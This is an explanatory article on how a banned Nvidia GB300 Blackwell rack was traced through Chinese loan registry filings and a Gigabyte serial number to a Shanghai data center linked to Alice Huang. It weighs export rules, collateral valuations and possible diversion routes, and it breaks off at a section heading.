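# How banned Nvidia Blackwell hardware was traced to a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang

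## What was reported, and what the hardware is

Blackwell is a generation of chips from the US company Nvidia for training and running artificial intelligence models. Shipping these chips to China has always required a US government license. On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg News reported that some had reached a data center in Shanghai. Its reporters Andy Lin, Mackenzie Hawkins and Kari Soo Lindberg had read loan documents that companies had submitted to Chinese regulators, which place Blackwell hardware at a site known as the Yangtze River Delta Project. One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a rack of 72 chips as collateral for a bank loan, so the bank could take the rack if the company did not repay. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a Blackwell server when it raised money from a leasing firm.

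The data center has ties to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who founded the Singapore computing company Megaspeed in 2023. Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). In November 2026 Washington blacklisted Megaspeed over the risk of diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a destination or user that their export terms do not allow. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware to the Shanghai site.

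Most of the public interest in Alice Huang comes from matters that don't help locate the hardware. One is her reported affair with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to whom she is not related. Another is a determination by US intelligence officials that she gave information to China's Ministry of State Security, according to *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Straits Times. The New York Times could not reach her for comment, and Jensen Huang has told Congress that he never gave her secrets.

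### One report and its copies

Nearly all coverage of the story goes back to the same three Bloomberg reporters. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) and the Free Malaysia Today article reprint Bloomberg's text. Haslam (2026), in *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*, relayed the news for Tom's Hardware. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, summarized it for The Next Web, and Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026) is a similar summary. These articles are not independent confirmations, so if Bloomberg misread a filing, the mistake is in all of them.

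Some later reporting is independent. Reuters and the New York Times each reviewed Chinese central bank records, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte checked its own shipments after Bloomberg named it as the maker of the rack.

Bloomberg described the filings as the first sign of Blackwell processors at a data center with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed, but Blackwell chips had been reported in China before. Almost a year earlier, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report from unnamed sources that smugglers had brought Blackwell chips into the country and that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using them to develop a model.

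### Chips, servers and racks

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at once. Training an AI model and getting answers from it both consist mostly of this arithmetic. Nvidia calls its AI chips GPUs, short for graphics processing units, because it first made them to draw video game graphics. A server is a computer that other computers use over a network. An AI server contains AI chips, one or more ordinary processors to direct them, memory and network connections. A rack is a cabinet that holds a stack of servers in a data center.

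Nvidia designs the chips, but other companies, including Gigabyte and the Californian firm Super Micro, assemble many of the machines that use them. The machines The Straits Times describes often go through distributors and other middlemen before they reach a user, so the company that builds a rack may not know who runs it.

In the Blackwell generation, Nvidia made the whole rack a product. The GB300 NVL72, the model that Shanghai Shuoyao pledged, joins 72 improved "Blackwell Ultra" AI chips and 36 of Nvidia's general-purpose Grace processors into one system. "GB" stands for Grace Blackwell and "NVL" for NVLink, the wiring between the chips. NVLink carries 130 terabytes of data a second across the rack, fast enough for software to treat the 72 chips almost as one large processor. Buyers pay for the whole rack for this reason, though they could fill an ordinary one with separate servers.

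Nvidia's specifications for the rack list 20 terabytes of memory on the AI chips and a speed of 1,080 petaflops at four-bit precision. A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations a second, and four-bit precision means that each number takes up only four binary digits, which makes calculations faster but less exact. The company also lists a higher speed of 1,440 petaflops for calculations in which the chips can skip over zeros. The chips are slower at eight-bit precision, which is more exact. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell*, a reference page from a chip research firm, lists 5 petaflops per chip at that precision, or 360 for the rack, while Nvidia's page for its own-brand version, the DGX GB300, lists 720 because it again counts the skipped zeros. All of these figures describe the same machine, so a speed quoted without its precision is not very informative.

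The rack also needs a lot of electricity. SemiAnalysis puts the draw of one chip at 1.4 kilowatts, or 2.12 kilowatts including its share of everything around it. At the higher figure, 72 chips draw about 153 kilowatts and use about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours over a year of constant running. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB300 NVL72 AI server in the flesh at Computex 2025* (2025) reports that the rack is also fully liquid-cooled. Using it therefore requires a building with a heavy power supply and coolant pipes, which in practice means a data center.

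TweakTown reported a price of $3.7 million to $4 million per rack, citing supply-chain reports from before mass production began. That price was for lawful buyers, and a smuggled rack could well cost more. At the reported price, one rack would cost a little over a quarter of the $14 million that Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed.

Shanghai Kezhan's machine was a GB200 server. The GB200 is the earlier Blackwell model, but for many purposes it is not far behind the GB300. According to SemiAnalysis, the two have the same eight-bit and sixteen-bit speeds, and the GB300 improves only on four-bit speed and memory. It is less clear how much hardware "a GB200 server" includes. Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72 AI chips too, with 18 trays of four chips each. An engineer could reasonably call one tray a server, or use the word loosely for the whole rack, so the phrase could mean four chips or 72.

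Shanghai Kezhan also listed 32 servers with the H200, a chip from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. The H200 and H100, both Hopper chips, were the standard for training leading AI models until Blackwell replaced them. The H200 is weaker than Blackwell chips, and US policy has treated it differently from them since December 2025.

### "Too big to smuggle"

On May 17, 2025, eighteen months before the Bloomberg report, Jensen Huang told the same news agency in an interview in Taipei that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (2025), he said that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes and would not be going "in your pocket or your backpack anytime soon". Fortune also ran the interview. Bloomberg later paraphrased his remarks, fairly, as "too big to smuggle".

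He had the dimensions about right. According to The Business Times, a standard GB300 NVL72 rack is two meters tall, can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms and takes up about as much room as a very large fridge. That is too big to carry through an airport, but lawful customers receive these racks by ordinary freight. A forwarder who can deliver one to a warehouse in Malaysia can also deliver one to a port in China if there is no reason in the paperwork to stop it. A rack's size makes it hard to hide from an inspector who is looking for it, but does little to stop someone from declaring a false destination.

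A rack can be shipped in parts, so its assembled weight is hardly an obstacle to moving it. In the DeepSeek case, unnamed sources told The Information, a technology news outlet, that companies installed chips in data centers in countries where Nvidia could sell them. After inspectors had left, the sources said, people took the machines apart and shipped them to China. Nobody has shown that the Shanghai rack came the same way.

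In Taipei, Jensen Huang also argued that Nvidia's customers know the rules and police themselves. He has since made a narrower claim, in a statement for a congressional hearing on December 1, 2026, that Nvidia had complied with US export controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China. That can be true even if the Shanghai filings are entirely accurate, because it concerns what Nvidia believed when it sold the chips. The May 2025 claim that there was no evidence of any diversion is much harder to reconcile with a serial number in a Shanghai loan document. Nvidia has not answered Bloomberg's repeated queries, according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *Chinese Data Center Tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

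### What "banned" means

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 because it did not want its main rival in AI to train models on the best American hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, administers the restrictions. Whether a chip is covered depends mainly on how powerful it is, and anyone sending a covered chip to China must first get a license. Blackwell chips have always required one because they are far more powerful than the chips Washington effectively banned at the start (Fortune, 2025).

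The rules allow Blackwell racks to be exported to Chinese buyers with a license, but the US government does not authorize these exports, and President Donald Trump has said he does not want the chips going to China, at least for now. Newspapers use "banned" as shorthand for this combination of rules and policy.

Unlike the banned Blackwell chips, the H200 can now be sold to China under license. The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports that Trump decided to allow the sales in December 2025, and that in May 2026 the Commerce Department cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 units per license. The H100, an older and slightly less capable chip, has not been given similar clearance. A list of "restricted Nvidia chips" at a Chinese data center can therefore include both machines that could now arrive lawfully and machines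 that could not, so each machine's arrival date matters as much as its model.

The pledged rack holds 72 chips. They are better than the older H200, but under those caps a single licensed Chinese buyer is allowed to import about a thousand times as many H200s. Seventy-two chips will not decide who leads in AI, but the rack matters as evidence that somebody found a way to move a large, traceable and closely controlled machine. The same route may have worked on other occasions.

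The rule governs shipment. If a Blackwell rack is in Shanghai without a license, something went wrong on the way there, but the rack's presence does not show who was responsible. A company does not break US law merely by pledging such a rack to a bank.

### One rack and one server

Bloomberg described one GB300 rack, which it identified by serial number, and one GB200 server, which Shanghai Kezhan had described in a document. The headlines suggest more hardware than the filings contain. Tom's Hardware wrote of "racks" surfacing in China, and Slashdot of a data center "found using" the chips.

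The evidence for the rack is much stronger than the evidence for the server. The rack has a serial number, which lets outsiders check the borrower's account with someone who has no interest in the loan. Bloomberg entered the number into a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte as the maker, and Gigabyte later matched it to a shipment to a customer in Malaysia. The only evidence for the GB200 server is Shanghai Kezhan's own account, given to a leasing firm from which it wanted 90 million yuan. The company may well have told the truth, since it had reason to expect that the firm would want to know what it was financing. But Stan mentions no serial number that an outsider could use to check.

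A serial number is the better evidence, but it establishes only that a machine exists and who built it. For the machine's current location, the reader still has to rely on the loan documents. No reporter or official has publicly claimed to have seen either machine at the Yangtze River Delta Project. A pledge to a bank also doesn't prove that a rack is switched on, so "found using" goes further than the documents support. Reuters more carefully wrote that chips were "reportedly found" in Shanghai.

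The count of one rack and one server covers only the hardware in Bloomberg's report. On December 2, 2026, the New York Times published its own review of filings, which covered nearly 400 Nvidia servers at three companies connected to Alice Huang and her family. Twenty-eight of the servers had Blackwell processors. Because the companies are in Inner Mongolia, Anhui province and Shanghai, adding those 28 servers to Bloomberg's two machines would not give a total for one building.

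## Reading the loan filings

Although anyone who obtains a restricted machine has good reason to keep quiet about it, the Shanghai rack left a public trace because Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed against it. Lenders in China publish their claims to protect themselves.

Lenders record their claims in a public register because nobody can tell who has a claim on a machine by looking at it. A company could pledge one rack to two banks, or pledge a rack that it only leases, and if it then went bankrupt, several lenders would want the same equipment. The register lets a lender find earlier claims before lending. Many countries have long kept such registers for land, and China also has one for movable property, a legal category that covers nearly everything except land and buildings.

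China's State Council ordered a single national register of claims on movable property and rights in December 2020, and the Credit Reference Center of the People's Bank of China, the central bank, has run it since January 1, 2021 (Reed Smith, 2021). The register takes seven kinds of claim, including pledges of production equipment and finance leases, according to the People's Bank of China's *China to Implement Unified Registration for Pledge of Movable Property and Rights*. In a finance lease, a finance company owns equipment and the user pays for it over time. By the end of June 2025, the system had 152,000 registered users, including banks and leasing companies, according to China Daily.

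### Who files and who can look

The lender makes the entry, but must first agree the contents with the borrower under the People's Bank of China's registration rules, the *动产和权利担保统一登记办法* (2021). The entry must identify both parties, describe the property and state how long the registration will last, from one month to 30 years. The parties may add the size of the debt, but for an ordinary loan they don't have to. The system then gives the entry a time and a number. The time matters because Chinese law generally ranks competing registered claims by the order in which lenders filed them.

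The rules don't require lenders to enter the property's location. A general description is enough if it reasonably identifies the property, and some lenders leave the location out. In April 2026, for example, Wuhu Century Longteng pledged 252 AI computing modules to Ping An Bank for a $70 million loan. The documents did not disclose where the equipment was, according to a Reuters investigation in The Korea Times, *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026). Both filings Bloomberg found gave a location for the hardware.

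Individuals can sign up online for a search-only account on the register, according to an older user guide from the Chongqing Municipal Government. But to find a company's debts, they have to enter its registered name. They can't search for "GB300" and get a list of every pledged rack in China. Reporters must already suspect a company before they look it up, so the filings they find depend on which names they try. Faisal (2026) also points out in *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center* that the documents cover only equipment that secures a loan, so machines a company bought without borrowing do not appear.

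The Credit Reference Center does not check whether the entries lenders submit to the registry are true, and it does not approve them in advance. The parties are responsible for the contents, and anyone who causes losses by supplying false material is liable for those losses. Under the rules, the lender must confirm that the collateral is genuine and search for earlier claims on it.

### Where Bloomberg's documents came from

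Reuters identified its source as the central bank's registry, where its reporters examined dozens of filings. It published its findings on November 25, 2026, two days before Bloomberg's story. Bloomberg's wording, as printed in The Business Times, is vaguer. It cites "documents submitted to Chinese regulators" and "filings from the lender" without identifying an office.

Bloomberg very probably used the registry, though this is an inference. The bank filed the record of Shuoyao's loan, as the rules require of lenders. The registry covers both equipment pledges and finance leases, and Reuters found other entries there for servers at the same data center. Banks and leasing firms also report to other Chinese authorities, but outsiders can't normally read those reports.

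If the inference is right, anyone with an account can repeat the search under Shanghai Shuoyao's registered name and read the entry, at least while the loan is outstanding. Once the borrower repays, the lender has ten working days to cancel the entry. The Credit Reference Center then stores the record offline for 15 years.

### The two loans

| | Shanghai Shuoyao | Shanghai Kezhan |
|---|---|---|
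| Lender | Shanghai Innovation Bank | A leasing firm wholly owned by a Shanghai government agency |
| Amount | 96 million yuan (about $14 million) | 90 million yuan (about $13 million) |
| Date | Documents submitted in November 2026 | Loan obtained in late 2025 |
| Nvidia hardware | One GB300 NVL72 rack | One GB200 server and 32 H200 servers |
| Serial number | Yes, for the rack | None reported |
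| Location | Yangtze River Delta Project | Yangtze River Delta Project |

Shanghai Innovation Bank began as the Chinese venture of Silicon Valley Bank, the Californian start-up lender that collapsed in 2023. Shalev traced both the bank and the leasing firm to the Shanghai government in *The Trail of Nvidia's Blackwell Chips* (2026). The bank also lent 200 million yuan to a third company, Shanghai Longjie, against Super Micro and Dell servers with Hopper chips, according to Faisal.

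The Business Times calls Kezhan's deal a loan, although the money came from a leasing firm. Leasing firms generally finance equipment in two ways. In a direct lease, the firm buys a machine from a supplier and rents it to the user. In a sale and leaseback, the user sells the firm a machine it already has for cash, then rents it back. The word "loan" suggests a leaseback, because that is the arrangement in which the user receives money. If so, Kezhan should already have had the GB200 server in late 2025. Under a direct lease, the server might still have been on order. In either case, the leasing firm normally owns the equipment until the user finishes paying, so the firm in this deal, which belongs to a Shanghai government agency, may legally own a restricted Blackwell server.

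Kezhan's 32 H200 servers have attracted less attention than its one GB200 server. H200 servers usually hold eight chips each, so 32 servers would hold 256, more than three times as many as Shuoyao's rack. If they were already in Shanghai when Kezhan listed them in late 2025, they can't have arrived under the US clearances of May 2026.

### What the size of the loan shows

The 96 million yuan loan looks far too large for one rack at the $3.7 million to $4 million per rack reported before mass production, but the amount alone doesn't establish how many racks Shuoyao has.

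A Chinese bank, however, would care more about what it could get for the rack in China, where restricted hardware costs far more. The available Chinese prices are for a smaller machine, the B300 server, which has eight AI chips of the same Blackwell Ultra type. One rack has as many chips as nine of these servers, so nine times the price of one server gives a rough value for the rack.

*倒卖B300*, a Caijing magazine article on the resale trade republished by Wallstreetcn, put the US factory price of a B300 server at about $550,000. Traders told the magazine that sellers in Shenzhen were asking 5.5 million to 7 million yuan in April 2026 and more than 17 million by October 10. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a black-market price of $2.8 million in early November. The headline calls the machine a "rack", but the price is close to what Shenzhen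 sellers were asking for one eight-chip server a month earlier, so it almost certainly isn't for a 72-chip rack. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) put the asking price at up to $3.4 million by late November.

| Price used | Estimated value of one rack | Loan as a share of that value |
|---|---|---|
| Rack price before mass production | $3.7–4 million | 350–380% |
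| Nine servers, US factory price | $5 million | 280% |
| Nine servers, Shenzhen, April 2026 | 50–63 million yuan | 150–190% |
| Nine servers, Shenzhen, October 2026 | At least 153 million yuan | 63% or less |
| Nine servers, early November 2026 | $25 million | 56% |
| Nine servers, late November 2026 | Up to $31 million | 46% or more |

A single rack would be worth far less than the loan at the US price, but about twice the loan amount at November's Chinese prices, which would leave the bank a comfortable margin.

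The higher estimates are shaky. Nine servers at the US factory price cost about a quarter more than the top reported price of a rack, so the method may overvalue racks. Ferreira put Chinese prices at five to six times US prices. Multiplying the reported price of a rack by that amount gives $18.5 million to $24 million, which is lower but still more than the loan. A liquid-cooled rack also has fewer potential buyers than a server that fits into an ordinary data center.

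These are also asking prices, and Caijing's reporting suggests that many of the offers never lead to a sale. One trader, Zhou Zijie, spent two months looking for B300 servers without completing a deal. Outside a Shenzhen hotel where an owner was supposedly staying, Zhou found 40 or 50 people, all of them middlemen. The one seller who seemed to have a machine would sell it only if the buyer also committed to eight more for later delivery. A careful bank would not lend against the full asking price in a market like this.

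How Shanghai Innovation Bank valued the rack is not public. In their guidance *中国银保监会 中国人民银行关于推动动产和权利融资业务健康发展的指导意见*, China's banking regulator (CBIRC) and central bank (the People's Bank of China) tell banks to check valuations against purchase contracts, invoices, customs declarations and market prices, and to revalue collateral more often when its price swings widely. An old invoice and November's market prices could have led to very different valuations of the same rack.

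Besides the rack, the loan may be backed by a guarantee from another company, other collateral or the money that customers pay the borrower for computing. Reuters found that the manufacturer Lettall Electronic had guaranteed equipment leases for its subsidiary Century Litong, which rents out servers and has listed equipment at the same Shanghai data center. 陆 (2026) reports in *硅谷观察｜当GPU变成抵押品* that when Nvidia and six financial firms announced a plan to finance AI hardware in August 2026, the head of Goldman Sachs, David Solomon, said banks look at the borrower's credit as well as the value of the asset. The borrower's credit matters even more with AI chips because Nvidia now releases a new generation every year, and an old one can lose much of its value before the loan is repaid.

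The registered sum may also overstate what a company has borrowed. Some pledges cover a series of loans up to a limit, and the lender must then register the limit, even if the company has borrowed much less. Bloomberg describes 96 million yuan as Shuoyao's loan, but outsiders can't tell without the contract how much of that sum depends on the rack.

The loan is therefore compatible with one rack or several. The filing is slightly better evidence of the number, because the bank would have had good reason to register any other racks Shuoyao pledged. An unregistered claim would give it much weaker protection against other lenders. But the filing would not show racks that Shuoyao owned and did not pledge.

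The same calculation for Kezhan is no more informative about its GB200 server. In a separate deal at the same data center, Reuters found eight-chip servers with declared values of up to $450,000 each. At the top value, Kezhan's 32 H200 servers alone would be worth $14.4 million, more than the roughly $13 million it raised, so the leasing firm could have provided the whole sum without assigning any value to the GB200 server.

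Declared values are a poor guide to purchases. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) cautions that these values describe the property a financing deal covers, which need not be new or separately bought. If a company refinances its servers, the same machines can appear in two filings, and adding up the filings would count them twice.

### How far to trust a description

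Lenders have a strong reason to describe their collateral correctly. If a description is too poor to identify the property, the parties bear the consequences under the rules, and another creditor may have a better claim than the lender. The borrower also has to agree to the entry and can later ask for corrections. A false entry would usually mean that the borrower deceived the lender or that both took part.

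But this reason applies more to serial numbers than to addresses. To defend its claim against another creditor, a bank needs to show which rack is its own, and it can do that with a serial number wherever the rack is. A wrong address weakens the claim much less. The bank would need the right address only if the loan went bad and it had to collect the rack. The rules require lenders to update an entry when its contents change, but a lender may not know that a borrower has moved a machine.

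A bank employee can also check collateral without seeing it, by copying the model name and serial number from an invoice. The invoice may be genuine even if the machine is in another country. Documents in this trade can be fake, too. When Zhou Zijie asked one supposed B300 buyer for proof of funds, the buyer sent a fake screenshot of large bank transfers. Customs declarations could be a better check on whether a machine had entered China, but only if the importer declared the machine truthfully. Zhou told Caijing that B300 servers now have to be disguised as something else to enter the country.

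Some of these worries are smaller for the Shanghai rack than for others. The rack did exist, because Gigabyte matched its serial number to a shipment in late 2025, about a year before the pledge, according to AsiaOne. Whoever supplied the number for the filing must have had access to the rack or its papers, since an invented number would be very unlikely to match a real Gigabyte rack of the right model. The remaining innocent explanation is that the rack never left Southeast Asia and Shuoyao pledged it on paper. In that case, the filing gave the wrong location, and a Shanghai bank made a $14 million loan against a rack it could not easily seize. This is possible, but a good deal less likely than the rack being where the filing places it.

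The entry for Kezhan's GB200 server has no serial number, so it is weaker on each of these points. "A GB200 server" could describe thousands of machines, and an employee could write it without having seen any of them. The server might have been on order, or someone might have written down the wrong model.

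## From the serial number to the first buyer

The loan filing for Shanghai Shuoyao's rack included a serial number, which Bloomberg's reporters entered in a public warranty database. The database listed Gigabyte as the maker, and the model matched Gigabyte's GB300 NVL72, according to *當全世界都盯著黃仁勳，輝達GB300機櫃在上海資料中心現身！？* (李, 2026) on the Taiwanese news site Storm Media.

### What a warranty lookup reveals

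Computer makers keep warranty databases so that owners and repairers can identify a machine and see whether it is still under warranty. The lookup gave the maker and model, which Bloomberg could use to check the lender's description of the rack independently.

The lookup did not show the buyer, the route or the rack's current location. A machine can change owners or countries without anyone telling the maker. Bloomberg evidently could not get a shipping date from the database either. Before publication, its reporters gave Gigabyte the serial number and asked when the rack had shipped and who first bought it, according to *輝達GB300遭爆流入中國！彭博點名技嘉 公司深夜發重訊澄清出貨流向*, a report from the Taiwanese broadcaster SET (三立新聞網).

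The method also needs a serial number. 李 notes that the 32 H200 servers Shanghai Kezhan listed at the same site have model names with a Gigabyte prefix, but the document gives no serial numbers for them. Outsiders can guess who made those servers but cannot match them to a sale.

### How Gigabyte's account developed

Gigabyte at first declined to answer Bloomberg's questions, citing company policy, but said that all its business followed the regulations in force at the time.

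On the evening of November 29, two days after the story appeared, the company revealed much more in a filing on the Taiwan stock exchange's disclosure site. It said the serial number belonged to a sample machine that it had shipped to a Malaysian customer at the end of 2025, after obtaining an export license. It also dismissed the press reports as speculation, even though the same filing confirmed the part of Bloomberg's story that was easiest to check. Liu Wen-chung, the company's spokesperson, signed the filing. English-language reports call him Vincent Liu.

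Liu held a press conference at Gigabyte's headquarters the next day. According to the Reuters story in AsiaOne, the company said it could not explain how the equipment had reached Shanghai, where it was never supposed to go. It also called itself a victim, a claim quoted in the headline of DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026).

Other reports from the same day are more cautious. *自家AI伺服器遭爆流入中國、盤中挫逾半根停板！ 技嘉急澄清：合法出口馬來西亞* (黃, 2026) reports that Gigabyte could not yet confirm that the rack was in Shanghai. The company had begun comparing its internal records with customs documents and had asked the customer for proof of where the equipment went. According to an AFP story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), Gigabyte was still investigating whether the reported rack was the one it had shipped.

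These accounts are consistent if tracing the serial number is distinguished from locating the machine. Gigabyte's records show which shipment the number belongs to, but the company has not examined a machine in Shanghai, so it cannot tell whether the rack that left its factory is the one now securing the loan. Some coverage missed this distinction. The headline of 楊 (2026), *技嘉否認「介紹」雙黃認識 查出2025出貨馬國伺服器現在上海*, presents the server's presence in Shanghai as Gigabyte's finding, and the article says the company was preparing to cut the customer off. Liu had threatened to halt shipments immediately only if Gigabyte found that the customer had breached their agreement.

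Reuters also wrote of "serial numbers" and "servers" in the plural, while Bloomberg described one rack with one number. The plurals probably don't mean that Gigabyte found more racks, because a rack contains many separate computers, each normally with its own serial number.

Gigabyte's confirmation that its own product matched a number in a Shanghai loan document is credible because the company had nothing to gain by giving it. Its claims that it had a license and had checked the customer are less credible because they serve its own interest, and it has not published documents to support either one.

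In April 2024, Reuters reported that ten Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through resellers, with some of the chips in Gigabyte servers. Gigabyte responded that it had sold no embargoed products to China since Washington widened its ban on November 17, 2023, according to Focus Taiwan. Reuters could not establish whether the resellers had bought the equipment before the ban widened, in which case the original sales might have been legal. That explanation doesn't work for the Shanghai rack, because Gigabyte itself dates the shipment to late 2025, when the restrictions on Blackwell chips were already in force.

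Investors reacted badly, and Gigabyte's shares fell as much as 6.76%, to NT$255, on the morning of November 30, while the overall Taiwanese market rose. The shares recovered most of that loss by the close, ending at NT$270.5, about 1% below the previous close.

### The Malaysian customer

Gigabyte has not named the customer. Most of what it has disclosed about the customer comes from a brokerage's note to investors, which 三立新聞網's *被指控替輝達走私GB300好憔悴？* summarized on November 30. According to the note, the customer worked with Gigabyte from 2023 to 2025 and signed a pledge not to ship the equipment onward, and Gigabyte had confirmed that the customer had no Chinese capital behind it.

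Gigabyte had no shipments left to halt if, as stated, its relationship with the customer ended in 2025. It also told reporters that it believed it had sent the customer further small shipments after the rack. Both could be true if those shipments went out in the last weeks of 2025, but the company has not given their dates or contents. The shipments matter to the investigation because, if they included more Blackwell hardware, the next step would be to locate those machines, and Gigabyte should already have their serial numbers.

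The check that found "no Chinese capital" may have missed an owner two or three companies back. The company says it used an ordinary trade-screening system at the time and has since adopted the one the US government uses. It says it now checks three or four layers of shareholders, the directors' backgrounds and any record of illegal transshipment. Two weeks before the press conference, it also began asking customers for contracts showing who would finally use the computing power.

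Gigabyte also played down the customer's importance. The brokerage note put Malaysian customers at a single-digit percentage of revenue, and Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports a similar remark about this specific customer. Even one percent of revenue at a company of Gigabyte's size would pay for quite a few racks, so a small share could still mean that a lot of hardware went the same way.

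Server makers send "samples" to customers who want to test a new model before ordering more. A whole GB300 rack is an expensive sample, at $3.7 million or more, but the model was new in late 2025, and a customer planning a large order might well have wanted to test one. Gigabyte has not said whether the customer bought the rack or borrowed it. If it was a loan, the customer had no right to sell the rack, and Gigabyte should have noticed when it was not returned.

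Gigabyte requires customers to assure it in writing that its hardware won't be diverted, and tells them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities. If the rack is in Shanghai, either somebody broke those terms or the customer lost control of the rack.

None of this identifies the company. Gigabyte declined to tell Reuters whether Megaspeed was a customer, though the brokerage note describes the two companies' dealings as normal business. No public evidence shows that the buyer of the rack was connected with Megaspeed.

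### Whose license was it?

Press accounts differ over who issued the export license. DIGITIMES reported that Gigabyte had obtained American permission before exporting the rack. According to the Central News Agency of Taiwan's summary in 三立新聞網's *彭博追查GB300流入中國 技嘉：流程合法合規*, Gigabyte's stock exchange filing said only that the company had applied for and received an export license under the required procedures, without naming the government that issued it. Gigabyte then promised to help customers apply for "US" export permission under a new US rule on chip shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Since it specified the United States there, it may well have meant another government's license in the earlier statement.

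The export rules at the time also make it unlikely that Gigabyte had an American license. In late 2025, the United States required one for sending Blackwell chips to Malaysia mainly if the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another restricted country. Washington introduced the four-country rule only in late 2026. That rule presumably covers Malaysia, since Gigabyte discussed its Malaysian revenue when estimating the effect. Gigabyte says it found no Chinese capital behind this customer. If so, it had no obvious reason to apply for a license.

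Taiwan has its own export permits for "strategic high-tech" goods, which include many powerful computers, so the license was most likely Taiwanese, assuming the rack left from Taiwan. DIGITIMES may have treated the two licenses in the filing as one. But it was reporting on the press conference, a day later, and Liu could have said something there that the filing left out. Gigabyte could settle this by publishing the license or naming the office that issued it.

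If the license was Taiwanese, trade officials in Taipei should have an application that names the customer, while Washington may have had no notice of the sale. "Fully compliant" would then mean that the rack left Taiwan with the required paperwork.

An American license would be more awkward for nearly everyone. BIS would have approved the sale of a rack that appeared in a Shanghai loan filing about a year later. It would already have the buyer's name, the stated purpose and any license conditions on file. The most likely reason a sale to Malaysia would have needed a license is that the buyer had a Chinese parent company, which would contradict what Gigabyte has said about its customer.

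Either way, Gigabyte describes a license for Malaysia. Sending the rack on to China would have needed a separate American one.

### From the factory to the loan filing

The table follows the rack from its maker to the bank, with the status of each step.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gigabyte builds the rack | Documented | Warranty database; Gigabyte confirms the serial number |
| A government licenses the export | Stated by one party | Gigabyte, which has not published the license |
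| Gigabyte ships the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 | Stated by one party | Gigabyte; no invoice or customs record is public |
| The customer receives the rack | Unknown | Gigabyte has described a shipment, not a delivery |
| The rack leaves the customer | Unknown | None |
| The rack enters China | Unknown | None |
| Shanghai Shuoyao acquires the rack | Unknown | No purchase record is public |
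| Shanghai Innovation Bank takes the rack as collateral | Documented | Filing of November 2026 |
| The rack is at the Yangtze River Delta Project | Stated by one party | The location in the lender's filing |

Both ends of the chain are reasonably well documented, but the four steps in the middle are undocumented. Over those steps, which took about eleven months, a 1.5-tonne machine apparently went from a customer in Malaysia to a borrower in Shanghai. No public record shows who owned it during that time or how many owners it had.

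In May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan, a company at the site, received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia, according to trade data that 李 cites. The paperwork described the goods as storage enclosures but classed them with computers, at $264,108 each. That price is far too high for ordinary enclosures but about right for servers with Hopper chips, and the total would cover roughly 42 of them. The shipment can't have included Shuoyao's rack, because Gigabyte had not yet sent it out, and Kezhan is a different company from Shuoyao. The shipment is only a reason to look closely at Malaysian freight records.

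### What could explain the gap

Resale is the most ordinary explanation. Such hardware often passes through middlemen, and Bloomberg reported that many products smuggled into China were first sold to buyers in places without restrictions. The first customer may have sold the rack to another company in Malaysia, which sold it again. Each sale should have left an invoice and a payment record. If so, the customer can show Gigabyte who took the rack and when, but it would still have to explain how the sale was consistent with its pledge.

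The customer may also have ordered the rack for a Chinese user from the start. On paper this could look much like a resale, and the difference is what the customer knew and when. Investigators would want to know where the money came from, including whether a Chinese company paid before Gigabyte shipped. They would also check whether the customer ever had a building in Malaysia with the liquid cooling and power that a GB300 NVL72 needs, since a company with nowhere to run the rack would have little use for a sample.

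Theft is possible but looks unlikely. Whoever lost a rack worth about $4 million would have good reason to tell the police and an insurer, and probably Gigabyte too. Gigabyte mentioned no such report at its press conference, although one would have helped its case. The rack could also have gone missing before it reached the customer, since Gigabyte has said publicly only that it shipped the rack. A signed delivery receipt would rule that out.

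Finally, the serial number may be a copy. Somebody could have put the number of a lawful Malaysian rack on another machine's papers, either to make that machine look legitimate or to borrow against equipment that was not there. The original rack would then still be in Malaysia, and the customer would have done nothing wrong. This explanation is the easiest to test, because the customer need only show the rack to an inspector. Since the cabinet's label could also be copied, the inspector would need to check the serial numbers of the computers inside, which Gigabyte should be able to compare with its production records. As of November 30, Gigabyte was still waiting for the customer's proof.

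Even if the serial number was copied from another rack, the Shanghai site could still have restricted hardware. If the bank did inspect a GB300 rack there, then a different restricted rack is in Shanghai, and its origin is unknown.

Resale and deliberate diversion are the most plausible of these, since neither requires an unreported theft or a forged identity. The evidence now public is not enough to distinguish between them.

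### Who has the missing records

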